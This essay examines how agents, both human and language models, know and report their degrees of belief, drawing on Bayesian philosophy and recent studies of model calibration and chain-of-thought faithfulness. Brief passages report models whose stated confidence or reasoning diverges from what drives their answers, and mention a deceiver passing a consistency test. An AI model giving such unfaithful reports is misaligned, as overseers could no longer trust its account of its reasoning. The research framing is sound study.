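# Can an agent know how its own beliefs changed, and can others check the reasoning it reports?

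## Credences, updates and reports: what there is to check

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An agent that reasons under uncertainty revises its credences as evidence comes in. It can then report how sure it was, how sure it is now, and why its credence changed. Philosophers ask whether even an ideally rational agent could vouch for such a report, and psychologists test how accurate people's reports are. The question now also matters in practice because language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) output probabilities along with long reasoning, and users tend to read that reasoning as the grounds for the answer.

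Yes-or-no belief is too coarse for this subject, because the change to check may only be a change in confidence. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* describes a physicist who reads about new difficulties with reactor design and still believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source, but is less confident than before.

### Coherence, updating and calibration

Credences are coherent at one time if they obey the probability axioms: none is negative, a certain truth gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible propositions is true equals the sum of the credences in each. *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, which add up to 1.05 instead of 1. If she bets accordingly, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and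 $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She spends $105 and collects $100 whether or not the proposition is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way a Dutch book.

Language models' forecasts can have the same defect. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) put 14 forecasting questions to the model GPT-OSS-120B for each of 100 stock-days (one stock on one day) and looked for combinations of bets that exploit inconsistent answers. These bets yielded a profit of at least 0.1 percent of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days, and of at least 1 percent on 6. The incoherence was mostly small, but rounding could explain a profit of no more than 0.005 percent.

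To stay coherent over time, an agent needs a rule for changing its credences. The standard Bayesian rule is conditionalization, which sets the new credence in a hypothesis H equal to the old credence in H given the evidence E. The agent drops every possibility that E rules out and scales up its credences in the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1.

Suppose a mechanic has credence 0.30 that a car's alternator has failed, and then sees that a warning lamp is lit. She knows that the lamp lights in 80 percent of cars with a failed alternator and in 20 percent of cars with a good one. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 0.80/0.20 = 4. Of 100 such cars, 30 have a failed alternator, and the lamp is lit in 24 of them. The other 70 have a good alternator, and the lamp is lit in 14 of them. So 24 of the 38 cars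 with a lit lamp have a failed alternator, a proportion of about 0.63.

There is a quicker route through odds. Bayes' theorem gives the new credence in H as

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E),

and the same formula holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other cancels Cr(E) and leaves

new odds on H = likelihood ratio × old odds on H.

A credence of 0.30 is odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 4 gives 12 to 7, and 12/19 is again about 0.63.

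Conditionalization, on its usual reading, allows no change in confidence without new evidence. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded decades earlier. He rightly became more confident in the theory, although he had learned no new data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious problem for conditionalization. It matters for any agent that reasons before it answers, because a change in its confidence during reasoning may be an error or a discovery.

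Calibration is a separate virtue, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events come true. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the propositions to which it gives a probability of 0.80 are true. A mechanic who gives every car a 0.30 probability of having a fault, whether or not the lamp is on, is perfectly calibrated if 30 percent of her cars have the fault, even though she has never updated on anything. Conversely, an agent that conditionalizes flawlessly from a bad starting point can still be badly calibrated. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is calculated by grouping predictions by stated confidence, finding the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that came true, and averaging the gaps.

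### Four questions about one change

Afterwards the mechanic explains herself. She was at 0.30, she is at 0.63, that is the move the lamp called for, and the lamp is why she made it. Someone checking this account has four questions to settle, which she might put to herself as follows:

1. What is my credence now?
2. What was it before?
3. Was the change the one the evidence called for?
4. Did the reasons I cite cause it?

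Each can go wrong while the others come out fine.

She can misreport her present credence even if she updated correctly. Say she remembers her earlier credence of 0.30 accurately, and the lamp raised it by the right amount, to 0.63, so that she orders parts and takes bets exactly as someone with that credence would. If she then reports 0.90, anyone who trusts her figure will conclude that she overreacted, because a move from 0.30 to 0.90 implies a likelihood ratio of 21.

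Or she might misremember her starting credence as 0.50. Going from even odds to 12 to 7 takes a factor of about 1.7, but the true factor was 4, so she will think she gave the lamp too little weight. If she then applies the factor of 4 to the remembered 0.50, she ends at 0.80 and has replaced a good update with a bad one.

She may also know her old and new credences and what caused the change, and still have updated wrongly. Suppose she accurately reports that the lamp moved her from 0.30 to 0.50. That change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If that ratio is wrong, she can't correct it by introspection and needs to compare it with the lamp's track record.

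A false claim of the fourth kind, about causes, is the hardest to detect because checking her numbers would not reveal it. Suppose she goes from 0.30 to 0.63, remembers both numbers correctly, and cites the lamp as her reason. In fact, she changed her credence because the owner insisted that the alternator had failed, which is worth nothing as evidence because every owner insists on something. She would have ended at 0.63 even if the lamp had been dark. If she is sincere, her explanation is a confabulation, meaning that it does not describe the real cause of her belief.

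An outsider who sees only two credences cannot fault the update between them, because any move between two values strictly between 0 and 1 fits some likelihood ratio. Faulting a single update requires an independent estimate of how strong the evidence was. A long series of credences can also be checked for the martingale property, which means that the next change should not be predictable, on average, from the series so far. In formal work, the introspection axiom further requires the agent to be certain of its own credences, and Reflection requires its present credence to match the one it expects to have later.

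### How a language model produces an answer

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe how a language model generates text. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the question is who directed *Fight Club*, the program may draw "David" first and "Fincher" second. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens.

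The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them using the surrounding text. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token of this text becomes input for what follows, so the text can influence the answer, but the answer doesn't necessarily depend on the steps as written.

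A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity, such as confidence, from a model's activations. To build one, they run the model on thousands of questions, store the activations, and label each run by whether the answer was right. They then fit the weights of a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations, leaving the model unchanged. On a new question, the probe turns the activations into a number between 0 and 1.

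### Four things called a model's credence

When someone writes that a model is "63 percent confident", the figure may have any of four origins.

A model's credence may be its elicited probability, which is the number it outputs when asked how likely something is. It may be a token probability, such as the probability of the token "True" after a prompt containing a claim and "True or False?". Researchers can also infer a credence from choices, by varying the odds of a bet and finding where the model switches between refusing and accepting. For example, a bet that gains 2 points if the alternator has failed and loses 1 otherwise is worth taking only at a credence above 1/3, so an agent who only wants points should refuse it at 0.30 and accept it at 0.63. Finally, the credence may be the reading of a probe.

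Part of the disagreement is about what a credence is. Keeling and Street point out that some theorists take it to be a real mental state that helps cause behavior, while others take it to be a number that summarizes an agent's pattern of choices. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences in the first sense, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also list mechanical reasons why attempts to measure those credences can go wrong. A model samples the tokens that make up its stated probability, so another run might have produced a different number. Token probabilities can also mislead because they apply to a particular piece of text, whereas a credence is in a proposition that many texts could express.

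The measured gaps between stated and internal confidence can be large. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen answer in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Across questions, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.135. One cause is that many models state a confidence near the top of the scale for nearly every answer, so stated confidence varies little. The study treats three questions separately: whether the two numbers rise and fall together, whether they are close in size, and whether either matches the share of correct answers. Which number is better calibrated remains unsettled. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions, and its own experiments show that which one is better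 calibrated can depend on how they are measured, even for identical answers.

Stated confidence is more than noise. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, mostly with the chain of thought switched off. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while activations just after the answer explained 38 percent. When they copied those activations from a low-confidence run into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell. Stated confidence therefore draws on something inside the model that token probabilities miss. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes stated confidence and token probabilities as partly independent, lossy readouts of a richer internal state.

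Choices match stated numbers rather better, at least in strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, one inferred number per case could predict the responses, and the elicited probability alone recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance. Weaker models changed their threshold for acting with the framing, and often required more confidence when the prompt presented the decision as a bet. Similarly, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stated beliefs matched the switch points of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 more closely than those of Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6.

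A model's decision can carry information that its stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model used, knowing the decision should not improve a prediction of the true diagnosis. It did improve the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and task that they tested, though often only slightly. The average gain in accuracy was about 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Passing this test would not prove that a model holds the belief it states, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

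Probe readings have the advantage of bypassing the model's own wording, but they may not show what the model itself believes. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a forecasting model made by Eternis, one of the two companies behind the study. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence, though the two were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But the probe had learned from thousands of outcomes, and some of its calibration may come from those labels rather than from the model. In a mathematics test on another model, which had already been trained in calibration, the researchers also refitted the stated confidence to known outcomes. Its error was then 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143. Yamin and colleagues point out more generally that labels bring in outside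 information, which makes it harder to call a probe's output the model's own belief. A probe may also pick up information that the model never uses.

Variation between runs also complicates the question about the earlier credence. Smolin and Wilder sampled several stretches of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. In the two models they tested, roughly half of the variation in the answers came from which reasoning text the model happened to write. A "before" figure from one run and an "after" figure from another may therefore differ even if the model received no evidence in between. Figures may also differ because they come from different measures, so a token probability of 0.30 followed by an elicited probability of 0.63 need not be an update.

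### Plausible, correct and faithful reasoning

Stated reasoning is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and correct if its premises are true and support the conclusion. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what produced the answer. Reasoning can be plausible or correct without being faithful, and faithful without being either.

Suppose the mechanic had said, "The lamp lights in 80 percent of cars with a failed alternator, so I'm 80 percent sure that this one has failed." Many people would miss the error in this reasoning, which ignores both her starting credence and how often the lamp lights when the alternator is good. Her statement may still be an entirely faithful account of how she got to 0.80. The mechanic whom the owner swayed is the opposite case, because she can explain the odds calculation correctly but it played no part in her belief.

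Testing whether a language model's reported reasoning is faithful requires some intervention. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the prompts of their forecasting model. In 23 percent of the removals that moved the forecast by more than 0.05, the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it would in a simple rerun. Reading the chain of thought more carefully would not have exposed those cases, because it doesn't show what the model would have forecast without the article.

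## How an agent could know its own degrees of belief

To check whether a credence changed as it should, one has to know what the credence is, and it isn't obvious how even the agent who holds it knows that. Hardly anyone could put an exact number on an everyday belief. People can say that one thing is very likely, another very unlikely and a third about fifty-fifty, but philosophers disagree about how they know this.

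In a 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, rejected the simplest answer, that a belief's degree is the intensity of the feeling of conviction that comes with it. He thought this view inconvenient, since feelings are hard to put numbers on, and also plainly false. People often hold their firmest beliefs with almost no feeling, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". The mechanic is surer that the car has an engine than that its alternator has failed, but she is likely to feel conviction only about the alternator. Ramsey measured belief by action instead, and in the same essay he gave the first theorem that derives degrees of belief from choices.

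In *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, Dogramaci (2016) agrees with Ramsey about feelings. But he thinks introspection, a way of knowing one's own mental states that outsiders lack, has had an undeservedly bad reputation among Bayesians since Ramsey. He thinks it need not work by detecting feelings.

### Inferring one's own credences from behavior

If credences are states that guide action, people could learn their own credences the way they learn other people's. David Lewis, who developed the best-known version of this view, held that ordinary people implicitly know a theory of how beliefs and desires relate to evidence and action, and that they apply it to both themselves and others.

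The theory has two principles. Under Rationalization, we ascribe to a person the credences and desires that would make her behavior, including what she would do in other circumstances, maximize expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence in that outcome. Under Charity, we ascribe the credences that are rational given everything her senses have taken in.

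Suppose the mechanic accepts an even-money bet that the alternator has failed, but refuses a bet that gains 1 if it has failed and loses 2 if it hasn't. If she cares only about the money, her credence lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Interpreting her charitably means assigning her the rational credence for someone who has seen the lamp and knows its record, which is 0.63. An onlooker with the same facts would reach the same figure. Her only advantage is that she has seen more of her own behavior.

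Lewis admitted that his account would fall short if several sets of credences and desires satisfied both principles perfectly.

### What choices leave open

Representation theorems seem to rule that out. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe the typical theorem in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If an agent's preferences obey certain constraints, exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of scale, one utility function together represent her as maximizing expected utility. One constraint is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

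However, the theorem yields only one function because it is restricted to functions that obey the probability axioms. The mechanic's credences are 12/19 that the alternator has failed and 7/19 that it hasn't. She accepts a bet if the possible gain times her credence in winning exceeds the possible loss times her credence in losing, so only the ratio of 12 to 7 matters. A colleague who follows the same rule with credences of 0.90 and 0.525 has the same ratio, so she accepts and refuses the same bets, although her credences add up to 1.425. A Dutch book wouldn't expose her either. It would work if she paid $90 for a ticket worth $100 whenever her credence in winning was 0.90, but by this rule she pays at most about $63.

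Dogramaci takes the general objection from several critics, including Meacham and Weisberg. An agent's choices single out one set of credences only if we assume that her credences obey the probability axioms, even when she meets all the constraints and maximizes expected utility. If we don't assume that she maximizes expected utility, her choices determine even less about her credences. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that without this assumption, the same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

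Different coherent credences can also lead to the same bets. Meacham and Weisberg note that the standard theorems assume that the value of a prize does not depend on which possibility is actual. Suppose money matters twice as much to a mechanic if the alternator has failed, perhaps because she would have to buy the part. With a credence of 6/13 (about 0.46) that it has failed, she would bet just like the mechanic whose credence is 0.63.

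Meacham and Weisberg's deeper objection is that representing someone in a certain way does not make her that way. A bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's credences and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem would still yield Holmes's old credences, which he no longer has. One could reply that this is impossible because preferences must change when credences and desires change this much. But this is an extra assumption, and Meacham and Weisberg think that everyday psychology counts against it. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise observes that the theorems don't show that the function built from preferences matches a person's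 degrees of belief.

Lewis did not rely on representation theorems, but Dogramaci thinks his account fares no better. Following the principle of charity, we ascribe coherent credences to a person, but the fact that she might be coherent is no reason to think that she is. This is a serious defect for an agent who wants to check her own coherence, because if she works out her credences by assuming that they are coherent, she will find that they are, whether or not they actually are.

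### Dogramaci's case for introspection

Philosophers have written a great deal about how people introspect yes-or-no beliefs, but almost nothing about how they introspect credences, or degrees of belief. Dogramaci therefore asks whether each of four current theories of introspection could be extended to credences.

On the self-scanning theory, the brain happens to contain a mechanism that reliably detects its own states, much as perception detects things in the environment. This mechanism might detect credences, or only which of two credences is higher, depending on how the brain is built. Constitutivists hold that believing something partly consists in being disposed to believe that one believes it. Similarly, having a credence of 0.63 might partly consist in being disposed to recognize that credence. Both theories allow that people could introspect their credences. But whether the brain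 has such a mechanism is an empirical question, and extending constitutivism to credences fits badly with how vague people are about their own confidence, unless the extension covers only comparisons between credences.

Peter Carruthers is more skeptical. He thinks people interpret themselves with the same faculty they use to interpret others, and that this faculty works only from sensory evidence, though some of that evidence is private, notably inner speech. The remaining theory, transparency, starts from Gareth Evans's remark that when a person is asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he considers the world and not his own mind. If he concludes that there will be a war, he can report that he believes it. Anyone who moves from "p" to "I believe that p" in this way ends up with a true belief about himself, since he must believe p to start from it.

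Dogramaci uses credal expressivism, a view about language that Eric Swanson and Seth Yalcin developed, to explain how inner speech or a yes-or-no question about war could reveal a degree of confidence, which neither seems to do at first. According to this view, someone who says "Ed is probably late" expresses a high credence that Ed is late without describing herself, just as "Birds fly" expresses a belief about birds without mentioning the speaker. A person who notices herself silently saying "there will probably be a war" therefore has evidence of her credence that nobody else has. A defender of transparency can also use this view to go from the judgment "probably p" to "I have a high credence in p".

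Learning one's credences from inner speech is only as reliable as the inner speech, and Carruthers himself doubts that what people sincerely tell themselves directly expresses what they think. Dogramaci replies that inner speech needs only to be some evidence of what they think. He also accepts that this method misses any credence never put into words.

His main worry about his own view is that introspection might reveal only the order of a person's credences, that is, which things she is more confident of than others. Order is not enough to check coherence, because the additivity axiom concerns sums. It is also not enough to check an update. Before she sees the lamp, the mechanic has credence 0.24 that the alternator has failed and the lamp is lit, and 0.14 that the alternator is good and the lamp is lit. If she knows only that the first credence is higher, she can tell that a lit lamp should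 raise her credence that the alternator has failed above 0.50, but she needs the ratio of 24 to 14 to work out that it should be 0.63.

Betting can't supply the missing information. Dogramaci points out that even if an agent knew her preferences and utilities perfectly through introspection, and maximized expected utility, these would entail only an ordering of her credences. He again looks to language, where people say things like "five to one that it rains", or that a die is twice as likely to land on some number from 1 to 6 as on an even number. Someone who finds that she judges a 2, a 4 and a 6 each to be a third as likely as an even number has learned that her credences in those three outcomes add up to her credence in an even number.

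This works well for dice, where symmetry provides the fractions. Dogramaci concedes that he has no account of cases that don't divide neatly. For example, he has no explanation of how a sports fan knows that her credence in a win by either team equals her credence in a home win plus her credence in an away win. Most credences that people revise in daily life are more like the fan's.

### Whether looking at the world is enough

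In *Transparency and Partial Beliefs*, Tang doubts that transparency can be extended to credences at all. Transparency was appealing because it let a person learn about her own mind by considering only the world. But if "80 percent likely" just means "I'm 80 percent confident", or expresses that confidence, then asking how likely rain is amounts to asking how confident she is, and she is no longer considering only the world. This is a problem for Dogramaci's version of transparency, which relies on such expressions. His account might still explain self-knowledge, but the person would get it by interpreting her own expressions of confidence, which is much closer to Carruthers's picture.

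To save transparency, "likely" must refer to something other than the person's own confidence. Tang considers the usual candidates, including relative frequency and physical chance. Someone who is 80 percent confident that the universe began with the Big Bang has no useful frequency to consult, since it happened once. Physical chance avoids that difficulty, but both readings fail when someone knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails but doesn't know which. Her credence in heads is reasonably 0.50, yet she knows that the frequency and the chance of heads are each either 0 or 1.

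Epistemic probability, the degree to which an agent's total evidence supports a proposition, does better because it gives the coin 0.50. Tang objects that people forget evidence. Suppose a fairly reliable friend once told someone something that raised her credence from 0.50 to 0.80, and her credence has since faded to 0.70. If she has forgotten what the friend said and learned nothing new, her remaining evidence may not support 0.70, even though her credence is still 0.70. She could consider how clear her memory seems, but that again requires introspection.

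People can also be unsure what their evidence supports. In Tang's example, a trainee doctor named Callum can't interpret the findings on a patient's tumor. A senior colleague he trusts tells him how likely the tumor is to be benign, but a loud noise keeps him from hearing whether the answer is "very likely" or "very unlikely". Callum now thinks that the evidence makes a benign tumor either very probable or very improbable. His credence that it is benign stays at about 0.50, and he knows that it does. He therefore doesn't learn his credence from his view of the epistemic probability.

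### Credences as beliefs about chances

*Belief about Probability* (Buchanan and Dogramaci 2024) defends a view of credence that treats such cases differently. Bayesians traditionally treat a high credence in rain as a strong attitude with the content that it will rain. Buchanan and Dogramaci treat it as an ordinary belief that the chance of rain is high, where "chance" means evidential probability, or how well the evidence supports rain. On their view, the truth of this belief depends on the evidence, but the belief is not about evidence. Similarly, the truth of a child's belief that it is noon depends on the time zone, though the child may have no beliefs about time zones.

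On this view, knowing one's credences is a case of knowing what one believes. This also suggests an answer to the problem of forgotten evidence, since a person can still believe that the chance is about 0.7 after she has forgotten why, just as she might with a date in history.

Buchanan and Dogramaci give an example similar to Callum's. A meteorologist knows that her data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but also that a drug has impaired her ability to read them, so she adopts a credence of 0.50. In their view, she has one belief about what the data support and another about the chance of rain, and only the second is her credence. They think 0.50 may even be correct, because her total evidence includes the fact about the drug. Tang, by contrast, assumes that the half-heard remark hardly changes what Callum's evidence supports. Buchanan and Dogramaci acknowledge that whether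 0.50 is correct depends on how evidence about one's own reliability should count, which is controversial.

Their view has more trouble with mathematics. They say that someone with credence 0.50 in Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers, believes that its evidential probability is 0.50. They also say that evidential probabilities match the credences of an ideally rational thinker. If such a thinker knows all mathematical truths, her credence in the conjecture is 0 or 1, so anyone who realizes this can tell that his own credence of 0.50 is a false belief about its evidential probability.

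The view has a good explanation of why introspection is so imprecise. Someone in pain can feel exactly how bad it is, so if credences had exact strengths in the same way, it would be odd that people can't find them. Buchanan and Dogramaci answer that a credence often has no exact strength. Sherlock Holmes is tall in the stories but has no exact height, and a person can likewise represent the chance of rain as high without representing any number. If they are right, someone who gives a probability of 0.86 may have come up with the number when asked, and a small difference between two such numbers need not reflect any change in what she believed.

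Buchanan and Dogramaci's view would also make some updates easier for the agent herself to check. They treat a conditional credence as a belief held under a supposition, so the mechanic believes that if the lamp is lit, the chance of a failed alternator is 0.63. When she sees that the lamp is lit, she can draw the conclusion by ordinary if-then reasoning. But other familiar patterns of reasoning stop working. Suppose that at least one of two children is a girl. The chance that both are girls is 1/3. Yet the chance is 1/2 if the older is a girl, and also 1/2 if the younger is, so reasoning by cases wrongly gives 1/2. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that everyone who uses such conditionals faces this problem.

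Judging one's past credences also becomes less straightforward. On their account, people should assess every belief about chance, including their own earlier ones, by the evidence they have now. The mechanic, whose credence is now 0.63, should therefore say she was wrong when it was 0.30, although 0.30 was rational at the time. Her saying so does not mean that she reasoned badly.

### Having the right credence for the right reason

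The mechanic whom the owner swayed knew her credence, and it was the right one, but she held it for a bad reason. In *Basing for the Bayesian*, Gibbs (2019) describes two jurors who hear and understand the same strong evidence of guilt. Miss Knowit becomes confident because of the evidence, while Miss Not becomes equally confident because the defendant looks suspicious. Both have the credence that conditionalization requires, but Miss Knowit has clearly done better. Philosophers call the reason for which someone holds a belief the basis of that belief.

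Many epistemologists hold that a well-formed belief must be based on whatever makes it the right belief to have. For a Bayesian, a credence is right because it results from conditionalization and coheres with the agent's other credences. The evidence alone is therefore not a sufficient basis. Gibbs imagines someone whose credence in "P or Q" equals the sum of her credences in two incompatible propositions P and Q only because she read it in tea leaves. She may follow her evidence faithfully afterwards, but conditionalization preserves additivity only if her initial credences were additive, and they were additive by luck.

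So coherence itself must be one of the bases of her credences, and the standard accounts of basing make that impossible or hopelessly difficult. On the causal account, the basis of a credence is what causes it. Coherence can't cause a credence, because it is a feature of all her credences at one moment, including that one. On the other main account, which Gibbs calls doxastic, a basis is whatever she takes to be a reason for the credence. To take coherence as a reason, she would have to check the credence against all her other credences. Testing even 138 propositions for consistency with a truth table would take more than twenty billion years, even if each line took only as long as light takes to cross a proton.

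No agent, then, forms her credences in the right way, or even comes close. Since nobody's credences are perfectly coherent, it would be no surprise if everyone fell somewhat short. But Gibbs finds it unacceptable that Bayesians could no longer explain why Miss Knowit has done significantly better than Miss Not.

Gibbs responds by defining basing in terms of dispositions. A credence is based on R if and only if the agent is disposed to revise it if R does not hold. Miss Knowit would lose her confidence if she learned that the evidence was fabricated. Miss Not would keep hers, but might lose it if she learned that the defendant looked suspicious only because of the lighting. Gibbs also cites an experiment in which people condemned a fictional case of incest, designed to have no bad consequences, and gave bad consequences as their reasons. Many kept their judgment when reminded that these did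 not apply, so by Gibbs's criterion their judgment was not based on the reasons they had given.

Gibbs argues that an agent could have a disposition to correct incoherent credences without constantly checking them, just as a sundial shows the time without calculating the angle of the sun. He describes a deliberately unrealistic brain in which credences are levels of fluid in a container. Canals carry fluid from the regions for P and for Q into the region for "P or Q", so that the level there tends toward the sum of the other two. This structure keeps the credences additive without representing that they are.

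A person with such a brain could have well-founded credences and be unable to say what keeps them coherent, because she would have no record of it to introspect. She could try to find out what a credence is based on by asking herself what would change her mind, but her answer would be a prediction that could be wrong. Even an actual trial can mislead her, because she may hold a credence for two reasons, each sufficient on its own. If she loses one, her credence stays the same, even though that reason was one of its bases. Gibbs chose dispositions over simple what-if statements because of such cases.

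## Formal limits on certainty about one's own credences

Most formal models of belief skip the question of how an agent finds out its own credences and assume that it already knows them. The introspection axiom states this assumption. If C(q) is the agent's credence in a proposition q, then

if C(q) = t, then C(C(q) = t) = 1.

If a mechanic's credence that an alternator has failed is 12/19, the mechanic is therefore certain that this credence is 12/19 and gives no credence to its being slightly higher or lower.

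The Reflection principle requires an agent's present credence to equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is. The mechanic obeys it. Before she looks at the dashboard, her credence that the lamp is lit is 0.38. If it is lit, her credence in a failed alternator will be 12/19, and if it is dark, 3/31. The weighted average is 0.38 × 12/19 + 0.62 × 3/31 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which is her present credence in a failed alternator.

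*Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) points out that Reflection always holds under standard Bayesian updating. Its defenders think violating it is as incoherent as breaking the probability axioms. Critics answer that the arguments for Reflection tacitly assume the introspection axiom, which they find implausible.

### An agent who misses her own uncertainty

Zollman and Dorst examine the dispute through the example of an agent whose credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5. She knows that if it lands heads, she will learn this tomorrow and become certain of it, and that if it lands tails, she will fail to update and her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than her present credence of 0.5.

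Raising her present credence to 0.75 wouldn't make it match her expected future credence. If tails would still leave her credence unchanged, her expected future credence would also rise, to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. The two are equal only if she is already certain that an unflipped coin will land heads.

It may seem that she could easily correct herself tomorrow. She knows that heads would make her certain of heads, so if she finds herself uncertain, she should be able to infer tails. Most people would reason the same way if a friend promised to call when a coin landed heads and no call came.

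Suppose an agent becomes certain of heads if a coin lands heads, has a credence of 0.5 in heads if it lands tails, and knows that she responds this way. If the coin lands tails, she is 50 percent confident that it landed heads, and therefore 50 percent confident that she is certain of heads. She doesn't know that she is uncertain. Her credence that her credence in heads is 0.5 is itself only 0.5, but the introspection axiom requires it to be 1. Zollman and Dorst call her the non-introspective agent. She can't know her own credences if they are to be coherent at each time and she is to keep knowing how she responds to heads and tails.

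They compare her with an unstable agent, who updates in the same way but always knows her own credences. After tails, the unstable agent knows that her credence in heads is 0.5. She fails to infer tails only because she now thinks that heads might also have left her uncertain, although yesterday she was certain that it would not.

### Three ways to bet against her

Zollman and Dorst test whether a bookie could make a Dutch book against either agent. The fictional bookie represents the worst decisions an agent might face. He may use only information that the agent is in a position to have, because losing to someone who has peeked at the coin would not be a sign of irrationality. The bookie and the agent both know in advance how the agent will respond to each outcome.

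In the sportsbook version, the agent posts her credences as prices, and the bookie may buy or sell at those prices. Today he pays her $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads. If her price for heads is $1 tomorrow, the coin has landed heads. He does nothing more, and she pays him $1 for the ticket, so she is down $0.50. If her price is still $0.50, the coin has landed tails. He sells her two tickets on heads for $1 in total, which are worthless, so she is also down $0.50. The bookie can do this by looking only at her prices, without seeing the coin.

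The non-introspective agent loses money if she doesn't revise her credences, but unlike the unstable agent, she can avoid this. She can notice that she is about to post $0.50, realize that she would do this only after tails, and lower her price to zero. Her revised credences then satisfy Reflection, so she violated it only until she had to act.

Posting prices may force her to look at her own credences, so in the offered-bets version the bookie proposes each bet and she only accepts or refuses. He buys ten $1 tickets on heads from her for $5, and the next day he offers to sell one back for $0.99. She accepts only if the coin has landed heads, and then she loses $4.99 overall. If she refuses, the coin has landed tails, and he offers her twenty tickets on heads for $10, which is a fair price at a credence of 0.5. She accepts and loses $5 overall. As before, the non-introspective agent can avoid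 the loss by learning from her own refusal, but she then stops violating Reflection.

In the fixed-option version, which comes from earlier work by Dorst and others, the bookie must decide today which bets to offer on both days, so he can't react to what the agent does. The unstable agent still loses. The table shows her winnings in dollars.

| | Heads, and she becomes certain | Heads, but she stays uncertain | Tails |
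|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −1 | −100 | +2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −93 | −1 |

Today she gives no credence to the middle column, so the first bet has an expected value of $0.50 and she takes it. If the coin lands tails, she will divide her credence equally between the last two columns tomorrow, which makes the second bet worth $2 to her. If she becomes certain of heads, the second bet has an expected value of zero, and she still takes it because the rules of the test have her accept any bet that isn't unfavorable.

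No fixed-option Dutch book works against the non-introspective agent. Tomorrow she will either have the same credences as today or be certain of the truth, so she can expect to do at least as well on any decision by leaving it to her future self. Zollman and Dorst call this valuing her future credences, and they report that an agent values her future credences if and only if she is safe from fixed-option Dutch books. For agents who know their own credences, valuing their future credences is also equivalent to satisfying Reflection. An agent who violates Reflection can therefore be safe from these books only if she doesn't know her own credences.

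She could also satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin and keeping her credence at 0.5. But she would then give up what she could have learned from heads just because she learns nothing from tails. Zollman and Dorst don't find it obvious that incoherence is worse than ignoring information if she has no way of noticing her own uncertainty.

### Why it matters whether she acts on her credences

In the first two versions of the test, the bookie wins by inferring the agent's credence from her behavior. This works only if he knows that she reliably acts on her credences. If she knows this too, she can find out her credence by acting. Some actions won't reveal which credence she has. For example, she would accept a bet that gains $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails whether her credence in heads is 0.5 or 1. But once she does something she would do at only one of these credences, she knows which one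 she has.

The same assumption explains why it sounds absurd to say "it's 40 percent likely, but I have no idea how likely I think it is". A speaker who knows that the first half reliably expresses her credence learns her credence by saying it. The absurdity disappears if she presents the 40 percent as a guess about her own opinion.

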